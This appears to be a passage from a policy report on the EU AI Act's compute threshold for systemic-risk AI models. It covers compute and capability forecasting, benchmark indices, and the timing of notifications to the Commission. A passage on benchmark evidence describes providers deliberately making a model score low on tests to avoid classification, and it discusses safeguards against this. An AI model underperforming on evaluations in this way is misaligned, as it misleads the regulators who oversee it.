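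The formula assumes that compute grows smoothly, but companies train models one at a time. If the company at 10^24 FLOP trains one large model a year and triples its compute each time, its next three models will take 3×10^24, 9×10^24 and 2.7×10^25 FLOP. The third crosses the threshold after three years, instead of the 2.1 the formula predicts. The second falls just short, so a modest increase in post-training compute could bring the crossing forward by a year. The formula gives a rough date to start watching, but the provider still has to forecast the individual runs.

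It is often easier to estimate g from its components, which are growth in hardware spending, in performance per dollar and in the length of the run. In Epoch AI's median projection for the largest runs in the industry, spending grows about 3 times a year, performance per dollar 1.3 times and duration 1.13 times, which multiply to a g of about 4.4. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* show performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year since 2023. At that rate, a company that doubles its hardware budget every year and keeps its runs the same length would have a g of about 3. With a flat budget, g would be 1.49, and the company would need almost six years to get from 10^24 FLOP to the threshold.

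A single growth rate also hides the fact that pre-training and post-training compute can grow at different rates. Until recently, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The same article mentions an estimate that developers can scale up post-training for reasoning models tenfold every four months. If a company spends 7×10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1% of that on post-training, then scales up only post-training at that rate, its models will cross the threshold after about six and a half months. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last much more than a year, but the company would cross the threshold before then.

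### How fast the largest runs have grown

Companies with little training history may want to use the industry's growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives 1.7 years to reach the threshold if compute grows 4 times a year and 1.3 years if it grows 6 times, so uncertainty about the trend makes little difference. Whether the company will follow the trend matters much more, because Epoch AI measures the five or so largest runs at any time, and most developers don't have the money or chips to keep up with those.

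Even the leading companies may not keep up this pace. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* and *Trends in AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world total because they started with a fairly small share of the world's chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects the top companies to capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take two and a half years to rise from 10^24 FLOP to the threshold.

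### How many models have crossed

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. It considers another 22 models probably below that threshold but can't rule them out. To find candidates, its researchers reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository. They then estimated each model's training compute. They didn't separately count versions built on the same large model.

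Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, mostly those for models whose developers published the size of the model and its dataset, or details of the hardware. For several models without such details, the researchers estimated compute from benchmark scores. They used models with known compute to fit a curve of compute against scores for each benchmark, then used the curves to estimate how much compute the other models would have needed for their scores.

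Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24, so it would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. Statements from developers don't always help much more. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

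The count is also becoming outdated. In November 2026, Epoch AI's published list still ended with models from mid-2025. The list also does not show which models are in the systemic-risk class, because Epoch AI counts models wherever developers release them and does not know what arguments providers may have filed with the Commission.

### Forecasts of how many will cross

Epoch AI's 2025 projection covers a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. The researchers used hardware spending, performance per dollar and run length to estimate the compute of the largest training run in each future year. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it was between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier. Finally, they drew as many models from this distribution as they expected developers to release, and counted those above the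 threshold.

They did this for a median scenario that continues past trends and for two plausible extremes:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
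| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario has about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, so at least that many, and probably many more, would exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The projection covers only "notable" models, which are widely used, highly cited, very expensive to train or otherwise important. Epoch AI found that this restriction makes little difference near the frontier, but that at 100 to 1,000 times less compute, the total number of models could be four or more times higher. The threshold may well be that far below the frontier by 2028.

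The early years of the projection depend most on how many models are close to the largest run. Later, when 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional, the result depends more on how many models developers release in total and how they divide compute among them. The researchers also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for this training. The supply probably could not have supported their first version, so they lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030, which had been about $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one.

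Erben and colleagues forecast how many models in total would have crossed the AI Act's own threshold by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. Epoch AI's count of 33, or 55 with all the doubtful cases included, is near the bottom of that range. A range this wide is hard to contradict and gives a regulator little help in deciding how many staff to hire.

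Epoch AI's projection of about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 is more precise, but the list of models ends too early for anyone to check it properly yet. Epoch AI's published estimates put three models above that level: xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The shortfall could mean that developers trained fewer very large models than expected, or just that they disclosed too little for outsiders to identify them.

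On the public evidence, the compute used for the largest training run has grown much more slowly than the median scenario assumes. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP. At the median scenario's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, the record would have reached about 5×10^27 by September 2026, but Epoch AI's summary from that month still named Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, as the largest known run. Grok-3 may have been ahead of the trend when it appeared, and larger undisclosed runs may exist.

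### Why these forecasts fail

The most basic problem for outsiders is missing information. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the best-known models of 2025, fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's count gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, while the forum comment on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 implies 3×10^26 to 6×10^26, five to nine times as much. Outsiders are also unlikely to see how much private synthetic data a developer generated, although the compute used to generate it counts towards the threshold.

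A provider knows its own compute, but its forecasts can still fail because companies change how they train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how suddenly this can happen. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer calculated in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although the exact figures are uncertain.

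Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a much better use of money. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for training models to reason that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Since post-training was then so small, tripling it cost very little. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while keeping post-training at $2 million.

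OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, more high-quality training tasks and more time than OpenAI had, with Anthropic's models already ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Its total spending on research compute probably still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used so much of that compute. Someone who extrapolated from OpenAI's chips or spending would have forecast a larger GPT-5.

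GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If compute had grown as fast as it did for the largest runs, 5 times a year, it would have increased about 56-fold. The models with the most compute were often not the best ones. A company that only wants to keep up with the best models might therefore need to multiply its compute by no more than about 1.55 each year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would take more than five years to reach the threshold at that rate, compared with less than one and a half at the rate of the largest runs.

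The slower rate may not last. Once post-training takes up a large part of total training compute, tripling it takes nearly as much compute as tripling the total, so it no longer offers gains for little extra compute. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs then, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that shortages of good training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could prevent this. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in September 2026, but the experience with GPT-5 is a reason not to infer from a high score how much compute OpenAI used.

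A provider near the threshold should therefore not rely on one growth rate for long. If it moves its budget from pre-training to post-training, its next model may use less compute than the last, in which case the time-to-threshold formula will have given too early a date. If it then scales up post-training as well, total compute can rise faster than its past models would suggest. Both changes show up in the provider's internal budgets months before they reach any industry statistic, so it has to base its forecast on those budgets and should redo it whenever they change.

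## Forecasting capability when compute is a poor guide

A compute forecast shows whether the presumption of high-impact capabilities will apply, but not how capable the model will be. A provider may need to know both. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider can contest the presumption with evidence such as scaling laws and benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions or tasks), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Below that threshold, the Commission can still designate the model under the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*.

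The provider submits its arguments with the notification, which may fall due while the model is still in training. At that point the provider has to rely on predictions because it has no final test results. Even tests of the finished model may not reveal everything it can do, since, according to recital 111, a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood after its release.

The Act measures capability against the most advanced models, so a provider needs to forecast both its own model's capabilities and those of the best models that will exist at the same time.

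### Predicting the loss

The property that developers can predict best is a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and its training data. The most widely used form is:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The developer trains a series of small models, estimates the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) from their losses, and calculates L for the planned model.

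Compute is roughly proportional to P times D, so with a fixed compute budget a developer can enlarge the model only by training it on less data. If the developer chooses the best balance of model size and data, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute. If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and ten times as much compute would cut that part of the loss by about 29%.

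Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how well this works with very small models. They estimated the constants from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked their method on models of 67 to 134 million, and predicted the loss of models with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step changes the parameters. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

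A provider that tunes its small models carelessly could therefore get a bad forecast for its large one. The gap in compute between the small and large models also matters. Training a model with 268 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute threshold. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when developers extrapolate the loss, so a provider near the threshold would need much larger test models than theirs.

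Even an accurate loss forecast has limited value as evidence. Models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, but only if their developers pre-trained them on the same data. A provider can therefore compare its planned model with its own earlier models, but not easily with rivals' models, a comparison the Act requires. The forecast also leaves out any capabilities the model gains in post-training.

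### Predicting benchmark scores

Developers can instead try to predict test scores directly. In a 2024 paper, David Owen related training compute to results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the combined score but not individual task scores.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the scores of the best models. Two predicted the score directly from pre-training compute or release date. They used an S-shaped curve because scores rise slowly while a test is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. The other four first predicted an intermediate measure of general ability. This was either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers, or a common factor extracted from several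 benchmarks.

To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They made forecasts from the earliest group and checked them against the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The errors below are root mean square errors on six benchmarks, where 0.10 means ten percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
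|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Common factor in benchmarks | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best methods used no compute figures. A release date reflects both growth in compute and improvement in training methods, at least for leading models. This makes it useful for forecasting what the best models will be able to do, but a company well behind the leaders cannot use it to forecast its own model. Some test periods were only two months long, so the errors could be larger for a model that is a year away.

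The researchers then forecast results for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, if the agent used a simple set of tools and prompts, and 87% with the best available set-up. The forecasts differ this much because the set-up strongly affects performance. Without further training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, they expected agents to reach human-expert level around December 2026, but their 95% confidence interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to base a decision about notification on.

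Later tests confirm that forecasts for single tasks often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with lower loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also alter the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one research team's scores rose and fell irregularly while another's improved steadily, although both had trained models on some of the same data. The teams used different model designs and presented the questions differently.

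Better forecasting methods can reduce the error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores on 66 tasks would develop. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. The paper argues that no simple formula can describe the many ways scores change with scale. But errors on particular tasks can be much larger than the average, and a provider would have to persuade the Commission to trust a prediction that is harder to explain than a curve.

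Together with Owen's result, this suggests that a provider should forecast an average over many tasks and avoid relying on any single benchmark.

### Combining benchmarks into one index

An average works only if every model has taken the same tests. Older models often have no results on new benchmarks, and nobody bothers to run new models on old ones that they would pass easily. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI uses their method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

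score = σ(a · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit more capable than that scores 73%.

The researchers estimated these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

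Ho and colleagues also tested what the trend would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose as the worst case for their forecasting method. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, because developers then adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When they looked for a break in the trend, they found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their detection method falsely found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so this break may be less certain than it looks.

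A single number also hides differences between models. Compared with the index's predictions, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the one with images. A specialised model could therefore be stronger in its own field than its index score suggests. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work and employs two of its five authors, but the researchers published their code.

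### How capability separates from counted compute

Ho and colleagues used the index to estimate how much compute developers save through better algorithms and data. They first compared Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and found that ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units on average. Among the best models, excluding distilled ones, capability at a given level of compute rose by about 0.3 units a year. From these two figures, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

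The estimate depends heavily on which Llama models they used for the comparison:

| Llama family | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% confidence interval | Compute needed after a year to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times | 2 to 10 | 2×10^24 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 | 2.5×10^24 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 | 5×10^23 |

The last column applies the central estimates. Across the three families, the gain ranges from none to fiftyfold. When the researchers looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure and assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which they had too little data to check. A provider can reasonably expect large savings but should not put a precise figure in a legal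 argument.

Greater efficiency does not necessarily bring a model closer to the most advanced ones, because their developers benefit from it too. A company that uses the same amount of compute each year gains about 0.3 units a year from better methods, while the best models gain 0.55. To keep up, the company would have to multiply its compute by about 4.5 every year or improve its methods faster than everyone else. Of the two, faster improvement in methods is the one that could move a model into the systemic-risk class while its compute is still below the threshold.

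In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the Canadian AI developer Cohere made an early case that compute is a poor measure of capability. It pointed out that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the older 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question, and its example compares parameters, not compute, which also depends on how much text a model is trained on. But the paper also lists methods that improve a model without a matching increase in compute, such as removing duplicate or poor-quality data.

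Distillation makes compute an even poorer guide to capability, because a student model's total leaves out the compute used to train its parent. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate because compute used on other models could distort the relationship between a model's own training compute and its capability. A provider that plans to distil a very capable parent should therefore compare the student with earlier student models instead of using general scaling laws.

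Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between compute and capability since late 2024. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time, scored 2.09 on the index, while OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 2.29. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Compute used to answer a question, often called inference-time compute, is not part of training compute. A model that is given longer to reason can solve harder problems with no change to its training compute count. Erben and colleagues list this among the developments that have weakened the link between training compute and capability. The index values for reasoning models are from specific settings, such as "high" effort, and a lower setting would usually give a lower score. Any capability forecast should therefore state how much reasoning it assumes.

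### The Joint Research Centre's proposal for a capability test

In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre released six external studies on general-purpose AI models, including the JRC compute study. Another of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), sets out how a regulator could test for high-impact capabilities directly. Neither study represents the Commission's position. Marius Hobbhahn also co-wrote the forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues, which uses the same basic technique as the proposal.

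The authors suggest six public benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, with questions from many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, with questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, with the hardest problems from a mathematics test
- HumanEval, with short programming tasks
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified
- a subset of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

They combine the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. They demonstrate it with 33 models and only the first four benchmarks. They write each result as a number between 0 and 1, then multiply GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98. They then add these up and subtract 5.25, so that an average model in the group scores about zero.

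OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four benchmarks, which gives it a combined score of 0.99 with unrounded weights. The authors use GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference model, so 0.99 is the cut-off in their example, and nine of the 33 models reach it. They leave the real choice to the regulator and note that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two models would have reached the cut-off instead of nine.

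To save money, a provider could run the tests in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be ruled out immediately. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative minimum scores of 40% and 45%, and only models that passed these would take the remaining tests.

In the example, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold but scores only 0.52, while Qwen2.5 72B is below the threshold but scores 1.11. A capability test with this cut-off would include the Qwen model and leave out the Llama model, the opposite of what the presumption does. These scores are not reliable enough to classify real models. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known errors, and DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering.

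They also checked whether small errors in the scores would change the ranking. Adding random errors of about five percentage points left the order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91, meaning that about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. For a regulator, this is reassuring about the ranking as a whole but less so about models near the cut-off, where swapping places with the reference model would change the result. Mistral Large, for example, scores 0.94, and an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o.

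A forecast is even less precise. The best method that Pimpale and colleagues tested had an error of roughly eight points. If a provider's predictions were too low by that much on all four benchmarks, the combined score would be about 0.8 too low. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the combined score would typically be off by about 0.4. Eight of the 33 models in the example are within 0.7 of GPT-4o, so forecasts can identify clear cases but not close ones.

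Hobbhahn and colleagues expressly leave open whether their method is a suitable technical tool under Article 51. Until the Commission adopts such a test, a provider can use the method to organise its evidence but cannot rely on a score below the cut-off to keep its model out of the systemic-risk class.

### How a model falls behind without changing

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. They expect some models to drop out when the cut-off rises, because "the most advanced models" will by then be a different group. The index that Ho and colleagues built shows how quickly this can happen. These are its values for OpenAI's leading models at their highest reasoning setting:

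| Release | Model | Capability | Lead over o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 2.28 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.51 | 0.23 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.37 |

The Act does not define how close a model must be to the best one to count among the most advanced. In late 2025, the top ten models on the index were within about 0.2 units of each other. If a regulator had used that as its limit, o1 would have counted among the most advanced models at its release but not four months later, even though its score had not changed. With a limit of 0.3, it would have qualified for eight months.

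A provider can estimate when its own model will no longer be within m units of the best. If the best models improve by g units a year and the model starts x units behind them, this happens after (m − x) / g years. At 0.55 units a year, a model that leads on its release is 0.2 units behind after about four months and 0.5 units behind after eleven. New leaders rarely appear on schedule, so the real dates will be less regular.

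The same calculation matters before release. Suppose a company in August 2025 was planning a model for August 2026 and expected it to reach 2.5. That would have been only 0.15 units behind GPT-5, so the company would have had a weak case that its model was not among the most advanced. But on the trend of 0.55 units a year, the best model would have reached 3.2 by the release date, 0.7 units ahead (0.6 to 0.8 with the trend's confidence interval). The company should present the comparisons with both GPT-5 and the projected best model, because the Commission may not accept an argument that depends on models that do not exist yet.

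### How far to trust benchmark evidence

Benchmarks have an advantage over compute because they test what the model can do, whatever method its developer used. They are also cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest limits of about $1,000 and three days of one person's work for each benchmark, and most developers run such tests anyway. Models also tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks, so the choice of tests matters somewhat less.

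A benchmark is useful only while it can distinguish between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would remove a benchmark when the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score. In their data from February 2025, o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH-level-5. As the best models approach the maximum, weaker models' scores catch up with theirs, even if a gap in capability remains. A provider would therefore struggle to show with an old benchmark that its model is far behind, even if this is true. Very new benchmarks can have the opposite problem, since nearly all models fail them.

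Contamination also distorts scores. If test questions and answers end up in the training data, a model can score well from memory. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the tests and might add hidden questions. But they also want the benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models, and public questions are the most likely to end up in training data. A provider might then argue that its model's high score overstates the model's ability.

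*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues more broadly that benchmarks often measure something other than what the AI Act requires. It cites a review that checked benchmarks against 46 quality criteria and found that even widely cited ones often lacked clear documentation or a statement of their limits. The objection about mismatch with the Act applies most strongly to the later duty to assess risks, where a regulator needs to know about dangerous abilities and tendencies. Classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends on a model's general capability, which common benchmarks measure better.

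Developers normally want high benchmark scores for marketing, but the legal use of benchmarks also gives them a reason to score badly, because a low score could help keep a model out of the systemic-risk class. A provider could train its model to fail certain tests, or test it with poor tools and too little time to reason. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect damage to the provider's reputation to discourage this. That seems optimistic if the provider can send the Commission one result and advertise a better one from a different set-up.

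Their other safeguards are stronger. They specify exactly how to run the question-and-answer tests, which leaves little room for manipulation, although it is still easier to make a model underperform in agent tests. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. A provider that plans to rely on a low score should therefore test its model with good tools and ample reasoning time before someone else does.

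## Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

Once a provider forecasts that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the European Commission. Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires this "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". If the provider thinks its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, it must send its arguments with the notification.

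### When the two weeks begin

The two-week notification period starts either when the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider knows that it will. The date of crossing is easy to establish, but the provider normally knows beforehand, so a provider that knows in March that its model will cross the threshold in May cannot wait until May to notify the Commission.

*Recital 112* in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has put online, gives the reason for this second event. Because developers allocate compute in advance, they "are able to know" before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Early notice also lets the AI Office prepare for the model's release and start talking to the provider. This matters most for open-source models, because it may be harder to make a model comply with the Act once anyone can download it.

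The recital assumes only that providers can know before training is complete whether a model will reach the threshold. In the Guidelines, the European Commission goes further and expects providers to estimate total compute before they start the large pre-training run, since planning comes before training. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they should "closely monitor" their actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if either reaches the threshold.

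Suppose the company with 4,096 H100 chips starts its planned 57-day run of 8×10^24 FLOP without notifying anyone. On day 50, its managers extend the run to 78 days, which raises the expected total to about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The chips have performed only 7×10^24 FLOP by then and will not pass the threshold until day 72. But the company's notification is due by day 64, because it already knows on day 50 that the run will pass the threshold.

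The Guidelines also interpret "known" broadly. According to the European Commission, a provider may have to notify if it "can reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. The test therefore depends on what the provider could foresee rather than what it actually knows, and meeting the requirement need only be likely, not certain.

The first change has some support in the recital, which refers to what providers are able to know. It also prevents a company from escaping the duty by never doing the calculation. The second change is harder to defend. A company that sees a one-in-three chance of crossing does not know that it will cross, although some people would call that chance reasonably likely. But "known" cannot mean certain. Hardware can fail and managers can cancel a run, so nobody is certain that a model will cross until it has. If the Act required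 certainty, its words about future crossings would have no effect. Some probability short of certainty must therefore be enough, and one above 50% fits "known" better than one below it.

The difference may be small in practice, because the Commission tells providers to compare their estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is a median, the duty to notify begins at roughly a 50% chance of crossing. In the earlier forecasting example, the company that reserved two weeks for post-training had a median of 9×10^24 FLOP and a 34% chance of crossing, so it would only have to monitor its compute. With four weeks reserved, it had a median of 1.1×10^25 FLOP and a 65% chance, so it should notify. At 34%, the company could still face an argument over "reasonably likely", but it could show that it had documented an estimate below the threshold and followed the Commission's steps.

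Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify whose knowledge counts inside a company. Weeks before managers approve a run, an engineer may have a spreadsheet showing that it will cross the threshold. The recital links knowledge to the allocation of compute, so the date the company approves the compute budget is a sensible one to use.

### Notice for a model that is not yet on the market

Early notice is hard to reconcile with the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Read literally, the definition leaves a developer with nothing to notify until it releases its model. The developer may not yet be a "provider" either, since Article 3(3) defines that term partly by placing a model on the market.

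The European Commission ties notification to the developer's intention to place the model on the market. When the rules began to apply in August 2025, it expected notifications from companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its *General FAQ* likewise tells providers to notify "when developing" such a model, and refers to models "to be placed on the EU market".

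This reading fits the words "will be met" in Article 52(1) and a recital meant to let the AI Office anticipate releases. It fits the exclusion less well, because the exclusion depends on whether the model has been released, not on what the developer plans. That mismatch is probably the best textual argument for a company that wants to challenge the duty to notify before training.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP purely to study training methods. On the Commission's reading, it has no duty to notify. A year later, it decides to sell access to the model in the EU. The model passed the threshold long ago, so neither of the events in Article 52(1) gives a usable start date for the two-week notification period. Counting from the decision to release would be reasonable, but neither the Act nor the Guidelines cover this case.

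It is also unclear whether a large parent model counts as placed on the market if a company keeps it in-house to train smaller ones. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Continually producing training data for a commercial model might qualify, though the company could call this development work.

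### When developers know enough to notify

Erben and colleagues tried to identify when a developer can reasonably be expected to know that a model will cross the compute threshold. They compared six points, from the first infrastructure planning to the end of the training run. Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but less reliable figures. Once training has begun, the developer can measure its compute directly, but it has already committed most of the money. The figure is most accurate at the end of the run, but by then it is too late for preventive oversight.

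The body of the study settles on the point when the developer commits the hardware and fixes the configuration, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. The executive summary instead says that developers have sufficient certainty one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, yet should make the first notification when they finalise their compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training.

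These dates are hard to reconcile. If a developer becomes sufficiently certain only one to three weeks ahead, Article 52(1) cannot require it to notify the Commission a week or more before that. The earlier date makes sense as good practice or as a proposed rule, but not as an interpretation of "known". The dates are also approximate, and Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

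The early notice is the first of three stages in their proposal. The developer would send a more detailed submission after training and another when the model is final. They propose these later stages because there is no model to test before training, so the early notice can contain little about risk. The Guidelines include the early estimate but not the later stages.

The time a regulator needs to prepare also affects how early it needs notice. In one of the study's examples, the AI Office takes four weeks to set up its evaluation tools and assign experts, so it would need notice at least four weeks before the model is finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a full training run at two to six months, so notice given just before the run starts would leave enough time.

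The notification point that Erben and colleagues prefer works only if the developer trains its model in separate runs. A company that continually updates one model may never make a single large commitment. Erben and colleagues would require such a company to give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period, which they don't specify. They also ask regulators for a clear standard of "reasonable certainty", which is more demanding than the Commission's "reasonably likely".

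### What the provider files

A notification must contain the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a compute-based notification, the European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (such as 2.3×10^25), and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. According to the Commission's summary of the obligations, providers send this to a dedicated email address at the AI Office, which also offers practical guidance.

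Rounding to two significant figures can hide which side of the threshold a model is on. Both 9.96×10^24 and 1.04×10^25 become 1.0×10^25. A provider this close to the threshold should keep its unrounded calculation and explain it in the description of its method.

Erben and colleagues would ask for more:

- the number and type of chips for each training phase
- the expected utilisation and numerical precision
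- the method and its assumptions, including the size of the dataset and estimated hardware failures
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timetable with an expected completion date.

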